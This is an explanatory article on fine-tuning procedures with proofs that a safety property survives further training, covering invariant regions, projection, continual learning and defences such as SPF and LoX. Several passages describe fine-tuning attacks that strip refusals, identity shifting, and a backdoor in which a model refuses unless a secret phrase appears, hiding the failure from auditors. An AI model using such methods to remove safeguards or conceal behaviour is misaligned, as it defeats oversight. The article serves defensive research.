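# Provably Safe Update Mechanisms: Fine-Tuning That Is Guaranteed to Preserve a Safety Property

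## Why can further training undo a model's safety?

A provably safe update mechanism is a procedure for further training a machine-learning model, with a mathematical proof that the model it returns has a stated safety property, whatever data the procedure receives. The property might be that a chatbot refuses nearly all requests for help with crimes, or that a medical classifier keeps its accuracy on the diseases it already covers. People want this guarantee because they often retrain finished models, and retraining can unintentionally remove safeguards.

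### Parameters, training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, and the adjustable numbers in those steps are its parameters, or weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download, has about eight billion of them. Together they are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and every other model of the same design is another point in that space. Models at nearby points usually behave alike, but we have to find out how far that holds and in which directions.

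Training moves a model's parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small step would reduce that loss, takes the step, and repeats. If the parameters start at θ and move by u in total, the new model is θ' = θ + u. An *update mechanism* is any procedure that takes a model's parameters and a dataset and returns new parameters.

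A language model gets most of its training on a huge body of text, where the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is the later, much smaller round of training that adapts the model to some use. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer would like to see, and the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(answer | prompt; θ),

summed over the examples, so that each step makes those answers more probable. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a second network that imitates human preferences. It can also be a program that checks correctness, such as a unit test or a symbolic solver, an arrangement that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes under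 its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Training all eight billion parameters takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction must be the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so it still changes the model's weights, but in fewer directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

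Refusals are trained the same way. A developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests, or rewards it for declining, until the point moves to a part of the space where the model declines. Further training can move it out again, because the loss above has a term for every new example but none for the requests the model used to refuse. Two steps that improve the new task equally therefore lower the loss equally, even if one of them destroys the refusals.

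This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys performance on old material that the new loss does not cover. It happens to ordinary knowledge too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 general-purpose examples. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

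### What happens to refusals

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, which lets customers upload data but not see the weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then tested the models with 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses graded 5.

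One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised that rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another everyday collection, raised it slightly less. Deliberate attack was far more efficient. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the Alpaca result is the one that matters for honest users, who have no reason to suspect a problem. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes, forgetting and an ongoing tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not determine which was responsible.

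Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model. With 100 Alpaca examples, five passes and batches of 20, fine-tuning took 25 steps in total.

| Attack success rate | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
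|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

More safety training beforehand did not help much. When Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, attack success dropped to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the broken models' attack success back to zero. This fits the geometric accounts, which hold that fine-tuning disconnects refusals from the output more than it erases them.

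Openly harmful data still damage safety the most. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five models of three to eight billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Each model's attack success rate rose from under 9% to above 96%.

Other recent measurements, which deserve as much weight as the alarming ones, suggest that the effect of benign data on safety ranges from almost none to large, depending on the dataset. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B on a cleaned version of Alpaca and found that their safety changed little. On one set of harmful requests, with harm graded from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 afterwards. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, in which an automatic content filter flagged nothing, the same model averaged 2.82.

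Fine-tuning on Alpaca damages safety in some experiments but not in others, probably partly because the training methods differ. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and its harm score barely changed (1.01 before, 1.00 after). This is consistent with the LoRA column for 100 examples in the table, where attack success fell. Training settings also matter, as Qi and colleagues saw more damage with larger steps and smaller batches.

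LoRA does not reliably preserve safety. Its protection wore off by 5,000 examples on Llama, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. Choosing the data carefully can improve safety. According to *DataShield* (2026), randomly drawn instruction data weakened the safety of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, while the samples that its method ranked as least risky left models safer than before.

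All of these results come from laboratory runs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited publicly released derivatives of two small models. The Llama-3.2-1B derivatives scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-tuned version, with individual results ranging from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6. The eight checkpoints in that average include the raw model from before instruction tuning, which had the largest loss; without it, the mean loss is about 3 points. The Qwen3-1.7B derivatives showed no average loss of safety. Because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some with their safeguards removed, the averages are weak evidence about the typical downloaded model.

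Further training does erode safety, but how much it does so in a given case is hard to predict from the look of the data or the name of the method. Filtering the training set for harmful content does not solve this because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, the benign examples that weaken safety contain nothing for a filter to catch. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models in these studies have at most eight billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier models are as fragile.

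### Testing afterwards

Anyone who fine-tunes a model should at least test it again after every update and discard any update that fails. Retesting has two weaknesses, and the second is more serious.

One problem with re-testing a model after every update is the cost. Han and Takahashi's suite has 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts, and three judges assess the responses by majority vote. That is affordable for a single release, but may be too expensive for a company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers, or for a system that learns from new data every night. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) add in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that full re-validation can also be too slow, and that the data needed for it are sometimes no longer accessible.

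The worse weakness is that a test suite covers only the failures its makers thought of. Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning damaged some categories much more than others, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the most vulnerable, so a suite that omitted those would have made the model look safer. Tests can also be badly misleading when someone hides a failure on purpose. Goel and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase was present. Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 17.0% before this training. Afterwards the rate was 3.3% on ordinary harmful prompts and 93.3% with the phrase, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have concluded that the training made the model safer.

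Some papers on defences state this limit. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that fine-tunes a model, tests its safety, and, if the test fails, filters out suspicious data and tries again. The paper assumes that the safety test is a gold standard and excludes hidden triggers and ciphers from its claims. Testing on a fixed list of prompts cannot provide a guarantee, but whether testing with better statistics can is a separate question.

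### Measurements, heuristics and proofs

Almost all the evidence so far comes from measurements. The 75.4% in the table was measured with one model, one dataset, one training recipe and one judge, and it may not hold for other models, as the milder results show.

Most published methods for safe fine-tuning are heuristics, meaning that there is reason to think they will help and they have helped where they were tried. Goel and colleagues, for instance, estimate how risky each batch of training data is and pull the model more strongly towards its original behaviour when the estimate is high. This held attack success between 1.7% and 9.1% on harmful data that otherwise drove it above 96%. When another attack trained Qwen2.5-7B to adopt an unconditionally obedient persona, attack success rose from 3.4% to 16.0% despite the same defence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*,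 instead preserve the model's confidence in a small set of tokens typical of refusals, and they also report low attack success across several models and tasks. Neither result rules out that an untested dataset could defeat the defence.

A proof can rule out failures even in cases that nobody has tested, but only if its assumptions hold. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) derives an upper limit on how far safety can drift under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and shows that the degradation disappears if the reward and the safety objective are statistically independent. This may explain why training on checkable tasks can degrade safety less than supervised fine-tuning does. But independence depends on the task, so a trainer would have to establish it for each new task, and an attacker would pick one that violates it.

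Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, one that holds for every dataset, including one an adversary has chosen with full knowledge of the training procedure. Such a guarantee would have to come from the procedure itself, since it could assume nothing about the data. Can anyone build a training procedure that never produces an unsafe model, whatever the dataset?

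## What makes an update procedure provably safe?

The simplest provably safe update procedure ignores the data and returns the model unchanged. If the model was safe before the update, it is safe afterwards, but it has learned nothing. It is harder to find a procedure that has the same guarantee and can still learn, and to do that we need an exact definition of "provably safe".

### The definition

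Suppose that, before any new data arrive, a developer chooses a trained model with parameters θ, a distribution P of examples on which its behaviour matters, a safety property φ, and a threshold δ. The safety property is a function that scores the model's behaviour on one example, with lower scores better. The model has the property if its average score over P is at most δ. For instance, if φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 requires an accuracy of at least 90%.

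Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call an update mechanism M *δ-safe* if

for every dataset D′: E_P[ φ(M(θ, D′), x, y) ] ≤ δ.

Here M(θ, D′) stands for the new parameters, x for an input, y for its correct answer, and E_P for the average over examples drawn from P. (In the original, M returns the change u and the new parameters are θ + u, which comes to the same thing.)

"For every dataset" is a worst-case condition. The dataset may be empty, mislabelled or adversarial, and a mechanism that fails on even one dataset is not δ-safe. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the batches. The simplest way to handle them is to treat the random seed as part of the dataset, so the condition covers every seed too.

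The condition on inputs is much milder, because E_P is an average. With δ = 0.01 and a φ that is 1 for each harmful answer, a safe model may answer one request in a hundred harmfully, and those requests may all be of one kind. The distribution P describes the behaviour the developer wants to keep, and it stays fixed whatever D′ contains.

The formula does not include the new model's performance on D′, and it could hardly require good performance there, since D′ may be gibberish or contradict the old examples. Leaving the model unchanged therefore satisfies the definition whenever θ is safe, so showing that a δ-safe mechanism is useful requires a separate measurement.

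The starting model θ must already be safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive this from the empty dataset. They assume that a mechanism given no data returns θ unchanged, so θ itself must score at most δ. Without that assumption, a mechanism could ignore its input and always return a second, safe model, which would satisfy the formula even if θ were unsafe. But that would be replacing the model rather than updating it. The constructions below all keep the option of leaving θ unchanged, so a developer must first make it safe by other means.

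### The safe set

The *safe set* S contains every parameter setting whose average score is at most δ, whether or not anyone can prove it. A mechanism is δ-safe exactly when every output it can produce from θ lies in S.

To prove this, suppose first that M is δ-safe, and let θ′ be any output it can produce. Some dataset D′ produces θ′, so by the definition of δ-safety, θ′ has an average score of at most δ and lies in S. Now suppose instead that every possible output lies in S. Then for any dataset, M's output lies in S and has an average score of at most δ, so M is δ-safe.

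By this argument, the loss function, the optimiser and the training examples affect safety only through the set of models that training can produce, so a designer can leave all three unchanged and restrict that set.

It also gives a way to show that a procedure is *not* safe, since a single dataset that takes the model above the limit is enough to rule the procedure out. Ordinary fine-tuning fails this test. Let φ be 1 for a harmful response and set δ at 5%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses far above 5%.

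The same set appeared earlier in research on continual learning, where a model should learn a sequence of tasks without forgetting the old ones. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) define for each task the set of parameters that meet some criterion on it, such as an average loss below a fixed limit. An algorithm avoids forgetting if its output after each task is in the set for every task so far.

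Knoblauch and colleagues set a condition that is stricter than δ-safety in one respect, because the output must also meet the criterion on the newest task. The algorithm must therefore find a point common to the old sets and the new one. They argue that this is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast on all cases as they grow. Their illustration is a linear model whose error on each example must stay within a bound. It is unconvincing, because anyone who has kept the examples can find a common solution quickly by linear programming. For neural networks, the sets have irregular shapes and no such shortcut is known. A δ-safe mechanism doesn't need this search, because the current model is already safe and the mechanism may return it if it finds nothing better.

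### Regions and projection

Nobody can write down the full safe set of a large neural network, but one can hope to prove that some region lies inside it. An *invariant region* T is a connected set of parameter settings that contains θ and in which every setting has an average score of at most δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it a locally invariant domain, or LID. The set containing only θ qualifies, but it allows no updates. A useful region must be larger, and proving it safe requires computing bounds that hold for infinitely many models at once.

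Given such a region, any training method becomes safe with one extra step. Let the method propose new parameters in whatever way it likes, and then replace them by the nearest parameters in T. This replacement is the *projection* onto T, written Π_T, and the combined mechanism is

M_T(θ, D′) = Π_T( M(θ, D′) ).

Every output of M_T lies in T, and T lies in the safe set, so M_T is δ-safe by the equivalence above. This holds for any update procedure M, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or a person setting the parameters by hand.

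If T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, projection just moves each parameter that is outside its limits to the nearer limit and leaves the rest unchanged. For more complicated shapes, finding the exact nearest point may take a lot of computation, but returning any point of T is enough for safety. Even a rule that returns θ whenever the proposal falls outside T is δ-safe, though it discards more of what the model learned in training.

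Projecting once, at the end of training, is enough to satisfy the definition. Projecting after every step also makes each intermediate model safe, which matters if the model is in use while it learns, and it lets later steps take the limits into account. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, where the model is a policy that chooses actions.

One test used Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one map safely and then trained on a second map with the holes in other places. A policy counted as safe if it never picked an action that could lead into a hole on the first map. After unrestricted training, the agent completed only 10% of its episodes on the old map without an unsafe step, compared with 60% using elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a popular method that penalises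 changes to weights important for the old task, and 100% using projection. The agent mastered the new map with all three methods. These are averages over ten runs with a tiny policy and a complete list of unsafe moves. The theorem predicts a perfect score under those conditions, so the more informative result is that the restriction did not reduce performance on the new map. It did reduce performance on larger maps, with a modest drop on the 8 × 8 grid.

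Their second test shows that the protection does not extend to performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, a grid with good and poisoned apples, the policy trained with projection never chose a poisoned apple on the old task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training. The safety property required avoiding poisoned apples but not collecting good ones. Anisimov and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee that the region contains a policy that reaches the goal of either task.

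### A classifier with two parameters

One example small enough to check by hand is a classifier with two parameters, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), that accepts an input x = (x₁, x₂) when θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is positive. Training has produced θ = (2, 1), and the classifier must keep accepting (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). In the definition's terms, P gives these three inputs equal weight, φ is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and δ = 0.

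Accepting (1, 0) requires θ₁ > 0, accepting (0, 1) requires θ₂ > 0, and accepting (1, −1) requires θ₁ > θ₂. The safe set is therefore the wedge of the plane where θ₁ > θ₂ > 0. If (θ₁, θ₂) lies in the box [1.6, 2.4] × [0.6, 1.4], both parameters are positive, and the smallest value of θ₁ − θ₂ is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. These three checks prove that all of the infinitely many classifiers in the box are safe.

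A new task requires the classifier to accept (−1, 2). The current classifier gives it a score of 0, so it is rejected. Training produces the candidate (0.5, 2), and projection onto the box raises 0.5 to 1.6 and lowers 2 to 1.4.

| Parameters | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (1, −1) | Score of (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), before the update | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2), proposed | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
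| (1.6, 1.4), after projection | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The proposal learns the new task and breaks an old requirement. The projected classifier satisfies all four.

That case is lucky, because a new task can conflict with the safety requirement. For example, accepting the new input (−1, 1) requires θ₂ > θ₁, but accepting the old input (1, −1) requires θ₁ > θ₂. No safe update can learn this task, regardless of the region or training method. The developer can refuse the task or loosen the threshold. With δ = 1/3, rejecting one input in three would count as safe, so θ = (0.5, 2) would be acceptable without changes.

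Suppose instead that the new task is to accept (−9, 10), which requires 10θ₂ > 9θ₁. The best point in the box is (1.6, 1.4), which scores 14 − 14.4 = −0.4, so no point in the box accepts the new input. But the parameters (2, 1.9) accept it and all three old inputs. The mechanism misses this safe update because the box covers only part of the safe set. Training stalls at the edge of the box in both this example and the previous one, but the method causes only this failure.

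In this example we know the whole wedge, but projecting onto it instead of the box would move (0.5, 2) to (1.25, 1.25), on the wedge's edge, where (1, −1) scores exactly 0 and the classifier rejects it. An open set like the wedge contains no nearest point to a point outside it, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project onto the region together with its boundary. If the average score varies continuously with the parameters, the boundary is safe too. But accuracy changes in jumps, so a boundary point can be unsafe even if every point inside is safe. A box avoids this problem as long as the proof covers its edges, as it does for the box above.

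### Does a larger region always help?

If a region T lies inside a larger region T*, the lowest new-task loss L available in the larger one is at least as good:

min over T* of L(θ′, D′) ≤ min over T of L(θ′, D′).

Every candidate in T is also in T*, so enlarging the region can only add options. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore define a *maximal* invariant region, which is as large as possible by a chosen measure, such as volume, while every model in it stays safe.

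The inequality applies to the best model in the region, which a single projection may not find. The box in the example can be widened to [1.6, 3] × [0.6, 1.4] and still be safe. If training on (−1, 2) then proposes (3, 2), projecting onto the original box gives (2.4, 1.4), which accepts the new input with a score of 0.4. Projecting onto the wider box gives (3, 1.4), where the score is −0.2. The wider box does worse here because the nearest point is not the point with the lowest loss. It still contains (2.4, 1.4), so a trainer who continues training and projects after every step can reach that point or a better one.

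The inequality also doesn't apply when neither region contains the other. The box [2, 10] × [0.1, 1] is safe, contains the starting point (2, 1), and has about eleven times the area of the original box. Yet no classifier in it accepts (−1, 2), because that requires θ₂ to exceed half of θ₁, which never happens in this box. Volume is therefore only a rough guide to usefulness, and choosing a region that extends in the useful directions is a separate problem.

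### What connectedness adds

The definition of an invariant region requires it to be connected, meaning in one piece, but the safety proof uses only the facts that every output lies in the region and every point of the region is safe. The proof would also work for two separate safe boxes if the procedure projected onto each and kept the nearer result.

Dropping the requirement that the region be connected could even help. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function it computes, so the swapped network is exactly as safe. But it may be far from θ in parameter space, and if unsafe models separate the two, a connected region of safe models around θ cannot include it.

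Connectedness is useful in practice because an algorithm can look for a connected region around θ by starting at θ and growing outwards. In ordinary cases, connectedness also gives a continuous path of safe models from the old model to any permitted new one, so someone could in principle move gradually between them without ever running an unsafe model.

Boxes are convenient to work with mostly because they are convex, which is a stronger property than being connected. The straight line between any two points in a box stays inside it, so if two teams fine-tune the same model within the same safe box, the average of their parameters is also safe. In a region that is connected but not convex, the average of two safe models may fall outside. Convexity also means that any point outside the box has a single nearest point in the box.

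### Many updates and many tasks

The guarantee holds over any number of updates as long as the property stays the same, because a trainer can project the model onto the same region T after each one. This requires an absolute threshold. A rule that allowed each update to make the model "at most 1% worse than before" would permit a large loss over a hundred updates.

The problem is harder if each new task must also be protected once the model has learned it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend the definition to require that, for every possible next dataset, the average score on *each* earlier task stays within the threshold. Each task is checked separately because an average across tasks could hide the complete loss of one. The method computes a region for each task and projects onto the intersection of these regions. For boxes, this means taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper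 limit for each parameter.

In the example, the classifier is now at (1.6, 1.4) and accepts (−1, 2). It should continue to accept this input, which requires 2θ₂ > θ₁. Every point in the box [1.2, 2] × [1.1, 1.7] around the new parameters meets this condition, since the smallest value of 2θ₂ − θ₁ in the box is 2.2 − 2 = 0.2. The intersection of this box with the original one is [1.6, 2] × [1.1, 1.4]. Every classifier in the intersection accepts all four inputs, but a single task has reduced the area from 0.64 to 0.12.

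Without the old data, the first box is the developer's only record of the first task. Points outside it may be safe, but the examples needed to prove it are gone, so every later region has to stay inside the box. Each new task adds another set to the intersection, so the region can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow.

The intersection cannot become empty, provided the model has met the threshold on each task before the developer adds a region for it. Projection put the current model inside all the earlier regions, and the newest region is built to contain it, so the intersection always contains at least the current model. But the earlier regions may be so tight that the model learns the new task badly. If its score on that task is above δ, no invariant region for the task exists around the model, and the developer must accept a looser threshold or leave the task unprotected.

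*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) gives each task a box that lies inside the previous task's box. The method needs no projection because it writes each weight as the old centre plus the old radius times a number between −1 and 1, and training adjusts only that number. The new box is symmetric around the new weight, so its radius can be no more than the distance to the nearest wall of the old box. This is wasteful when training ends close to a wall. For example, a weight that started in [1.6, 2.4] and moved to 1.65 can keep at most [1.6, 1.7], whereas intersecting the old interval with a lopsided one could leave far more room.

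Wołczyk and colleagues tracked how much room the weights still had to change as a network learned five tasks made from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They added up the radii of the boxes instead of computing the volume, because a single frozen weight makes the volume zero. Stricter guarantees shrank the boxes much faster, but even the strictest setting left some room after the last task. On a sequence of 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, the network was still learning at the end. The researchers acknowledge that very long sequences or very deep networks might use up all the room, and that someone could deliberately design a dataset that does.

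Mirhosseini (2026), in *Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity*, studies how many tasks could fit even if the regions were known perfectly, in an idealised case where all parameter settings lie on a very high-dimensional sphere. Each task has one best point, and its acceptable region is everything within an angle of √(2η/λ) radians of that point. Here η is the increase in loss per dimension that the developer tolerates, and λ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises around the best point. A task with four times the curvature has a region half as wide.

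In high dimensions, the best points of unrelated tasks lie almost at right angles. For n such tasks, the point closest to all of them lies at an angle of arccos(1/√n) from each. If each task's region extends 60 degrees from its best point, at most four unrelated tasks can share a point. If it extends 80 degrees, at most 33 can. Related tasks have best points closer together, so more of them can share a point, and Mirhosseini models this by placing the best points in clusters. These numbers do not carry over to real networks, because the model assumes the same curvature in every direction, which Mirhosseini describes as the worst case for learning a further task, and its sphere is an abstraction. But the model shows that unrelated requirements can leave no point that satisfies them all, even when the regions are exact.

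Keeping some of the old data reduces the shrinkage, because the developer can prove a new region safe instead of cutting down the old one. In the example, a developer who has stored all four inputs can check that [1.5, 2.1] × [1.1, 1.45] is safe for all of them. This box contains the whole intersection [1.6, 2] × [1.1, 1.4] and extends beyond the original box. It also makes a task achievable again, since the point (1.5, 1.45) accepts (−9, 10) with a score of 1 and still accepts everything else.

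Knoblauch and colleagues give a general reason why memory helps. If any task might come next, a learner that never forgets must in effect remember every kind of solution that the old tasks permit, since the next task may rule out all but one. A box compresses this memory to two numbers per parameter, but omits the safe models outside it. Stored examples describe the safe set itself, as accurately as the sample allows.

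Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use stored examples in this way. When the model falls short of a target accuracy on the new task, their procedure draws 200 stored examples of each earlier task, computes a new region around the current parameters, and resumes training inside it. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, divided into five pairs of digits. In the hardest version of the test, the model has to tell all the digits apart without knowing which pair an image comes from. With 15,000 stored images, the procedure beat A-GEM on this version. A-GEM also reuses old data but gives no guarantee. The extra room therefore required a large memory, equal to a quarter of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

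## Is it enough to keep weight changes small or confined to harmless directions?

Keeping weight changes small or confined to harmless directions is generally not enough to guarantee safety. Projecting an update onto a region of weights makes it safe when someone has proved that the region is safe, but the restrictions below, which researchers have tried on language models, lack such a proof. Some penalise movement away from the old weights, and others block the directions that seem to matter for refusals. They often work well in experiments, although there are theoretical reasons why they can fail. One does have an exact guarantee, but only for inputs the trainer has stored.

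### Finding the directions that matter

Many developers publish a language model both before its safety training (the base model) and after it (the aligned model). Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives an *alignment direction*, d. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use it to steer fine-tuning. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖².

Here ΔW is the change in the weights, C⊥ removes the part of the change that lies along d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when the change lies entirely along d. It discourages other changes but doesn't prevent them, because training can still make them if they reduce the loss on the new data enough to outweigh the penalty.

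The argument for this penalty rests on a measurement by Yang and colleagues, who moved the weights of three chat models in straight lines and recorded how far each could go before its safety declined. Llama-2-7B could move 13 times as far along d as along the direction in which harmful fine-tuning had moved it. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2-7B and 67 for Gemma-2-9B. The harmful direction was also almost perpendicular to d, with a cosine of about 0.0006. Yang and colleagues concluded that a safe model sits in a "narrow safety basin", which is long in the direction of d and narrow across it.

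The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Random directions were also nearly perpendicular to d (cosine 0.0085), as unrelated directions usually are in a space with so many dimensions. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes. Many directions perpendicular to d are therefore harmless.

It is also unclear how much d contributes. If d is a single direction among billions, penalising everything perpendicular to it is almost the same as penalising all movement. As a control, Yang and colleagues penalised only movement along d, and the share of harmful outputs stayed high. But that penalty leaves nearly every direction free, so it would fail whether or not the choice of d mattered. A plain penalty on the size of the change would be a better control, but it is not among the six methods they compare with.

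Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, look for the sensitive directions again at every training step. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the new task's loss on a batch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient of a safety loss on one stored example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines.
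3. If the two gradients agree or are perpendicular, take the ordinary training step.
4. If they conflict, find the main directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, remove them from the task gradient, and take the step with what is left.

About ten directions per matrix are enough because safety gradients are concentrated in a few directions. In the three models tested, the top ten directions account for 85% to 90% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 32% to 48% for gradients from mathematics and coding data. The restriction therefore has little effect on task performance, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.7% on school mathematics problems with SPF and 84.9% without it.

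*LoX*, by Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), changes the starting point and leaves later training unrestricted. For each weight matrix, it takes the change that alignment made and splits it into components, ordered from largest to smallest. It then adds the largest k components a second time, multiplied by a factor α:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α · Proj_k(ΔW_align).

In the main experiment, α was 1.25 and k was only 6. Perin and colleagues chose the smallest k for which adding that many components to the base model brought attack success within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. The aim is to push the model further in the direction that made it safe, so that later training has to move it further before refusals fail. Pushing too far makes the model produce nonsense, and they had to reduce α to 0.5 for one Mistral model.

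The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer after fine-tuning. The test prompts and judges differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the three methods.

| Method | Model | Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 examples: news classification, 10% harmful | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| AsFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | the same | 73.6% | 15.2% |
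| SPF | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| SPF | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 98.5% | 24.0% |
| SPF | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | database queries | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| LoX | Llama-2-7B, aligned on 65,600 examples | Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| LoX | the same | identity shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| LoX | Llama-2-7B, aligned on 22,500 examples | identity shifting | 69.3% | 81.3% |

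SPF has the strongest results. Its 24.0% for Mistral is close to the 23.6% at which that model started. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success under SPF approached zero over longer training, while under the best rival method it rose to 26.4% on Llama after 20 passes through the harmful data. LoX is less reliable. It made the more weakly aligned Llama more vulnerable to identity shifting, an attack from Qi and colleagues that trains a model on a handful of examples to take on a new persona.

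With a threshold of 5%, the table contains counterexamples to δ-safety for both AsFT and LoX. It has none for SPF on Llama, but the harmful data were a standard set not designed to get around SPF.

### Why a small change can have large effects

A model whose weights have barely moved can still behave very differently, because a network has so many weights that tiny changes to all of them can add up.

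Suppose a model has a million weights, and its output on some new example rises by 1 for each unit of increase in any one of them. Increasing every weight by one millionth then raises the output by 1, while moving the model a distance of only 0.001 in weight space. Consider an unrelated input whose output responds in the same way to three quarters of the weights and in the opposite way to the rest. Its output rises by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so even this tiny update has half its intended effect on an input that the trainer did not mean to affect.

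Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general version of this. They consider a model that learns a few new examples by gradient descent on the squared error. *Spillover* is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other distribution of inputs. Their theorem gives a minimum for it:

spillover ≥ c · (γ‖r‖/σ)².

Here r is the model's initial error on the new examples, σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of movement in the weights, and c is a fixed positive constant. Learning the new examples moves the weights mainly within a limited set of directions. The overlap, γ, is the smallest typical change in the outputs on the other inputs per unit of movement in any of those directions. If every direction that helps with the new examples also changes the outputs on the other inputs, γ is above zero and some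 spillover is unavoidable.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the new examples completely, that it behaves almost linearly over the distance it moves, and that the new examples pull the weights in independent directions. It also weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ is a minimum over more directions. Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with linear models and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. Penalizing weight movement reduced it substantially, but spillover remained large when overlap was high. They did not test language models, and they say that confirming the explanation there needs more detailed study.

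Spillover also counts every change in the outputs, including harmless ones and improvements, so a minimum for spillover is not a minimum for harm.

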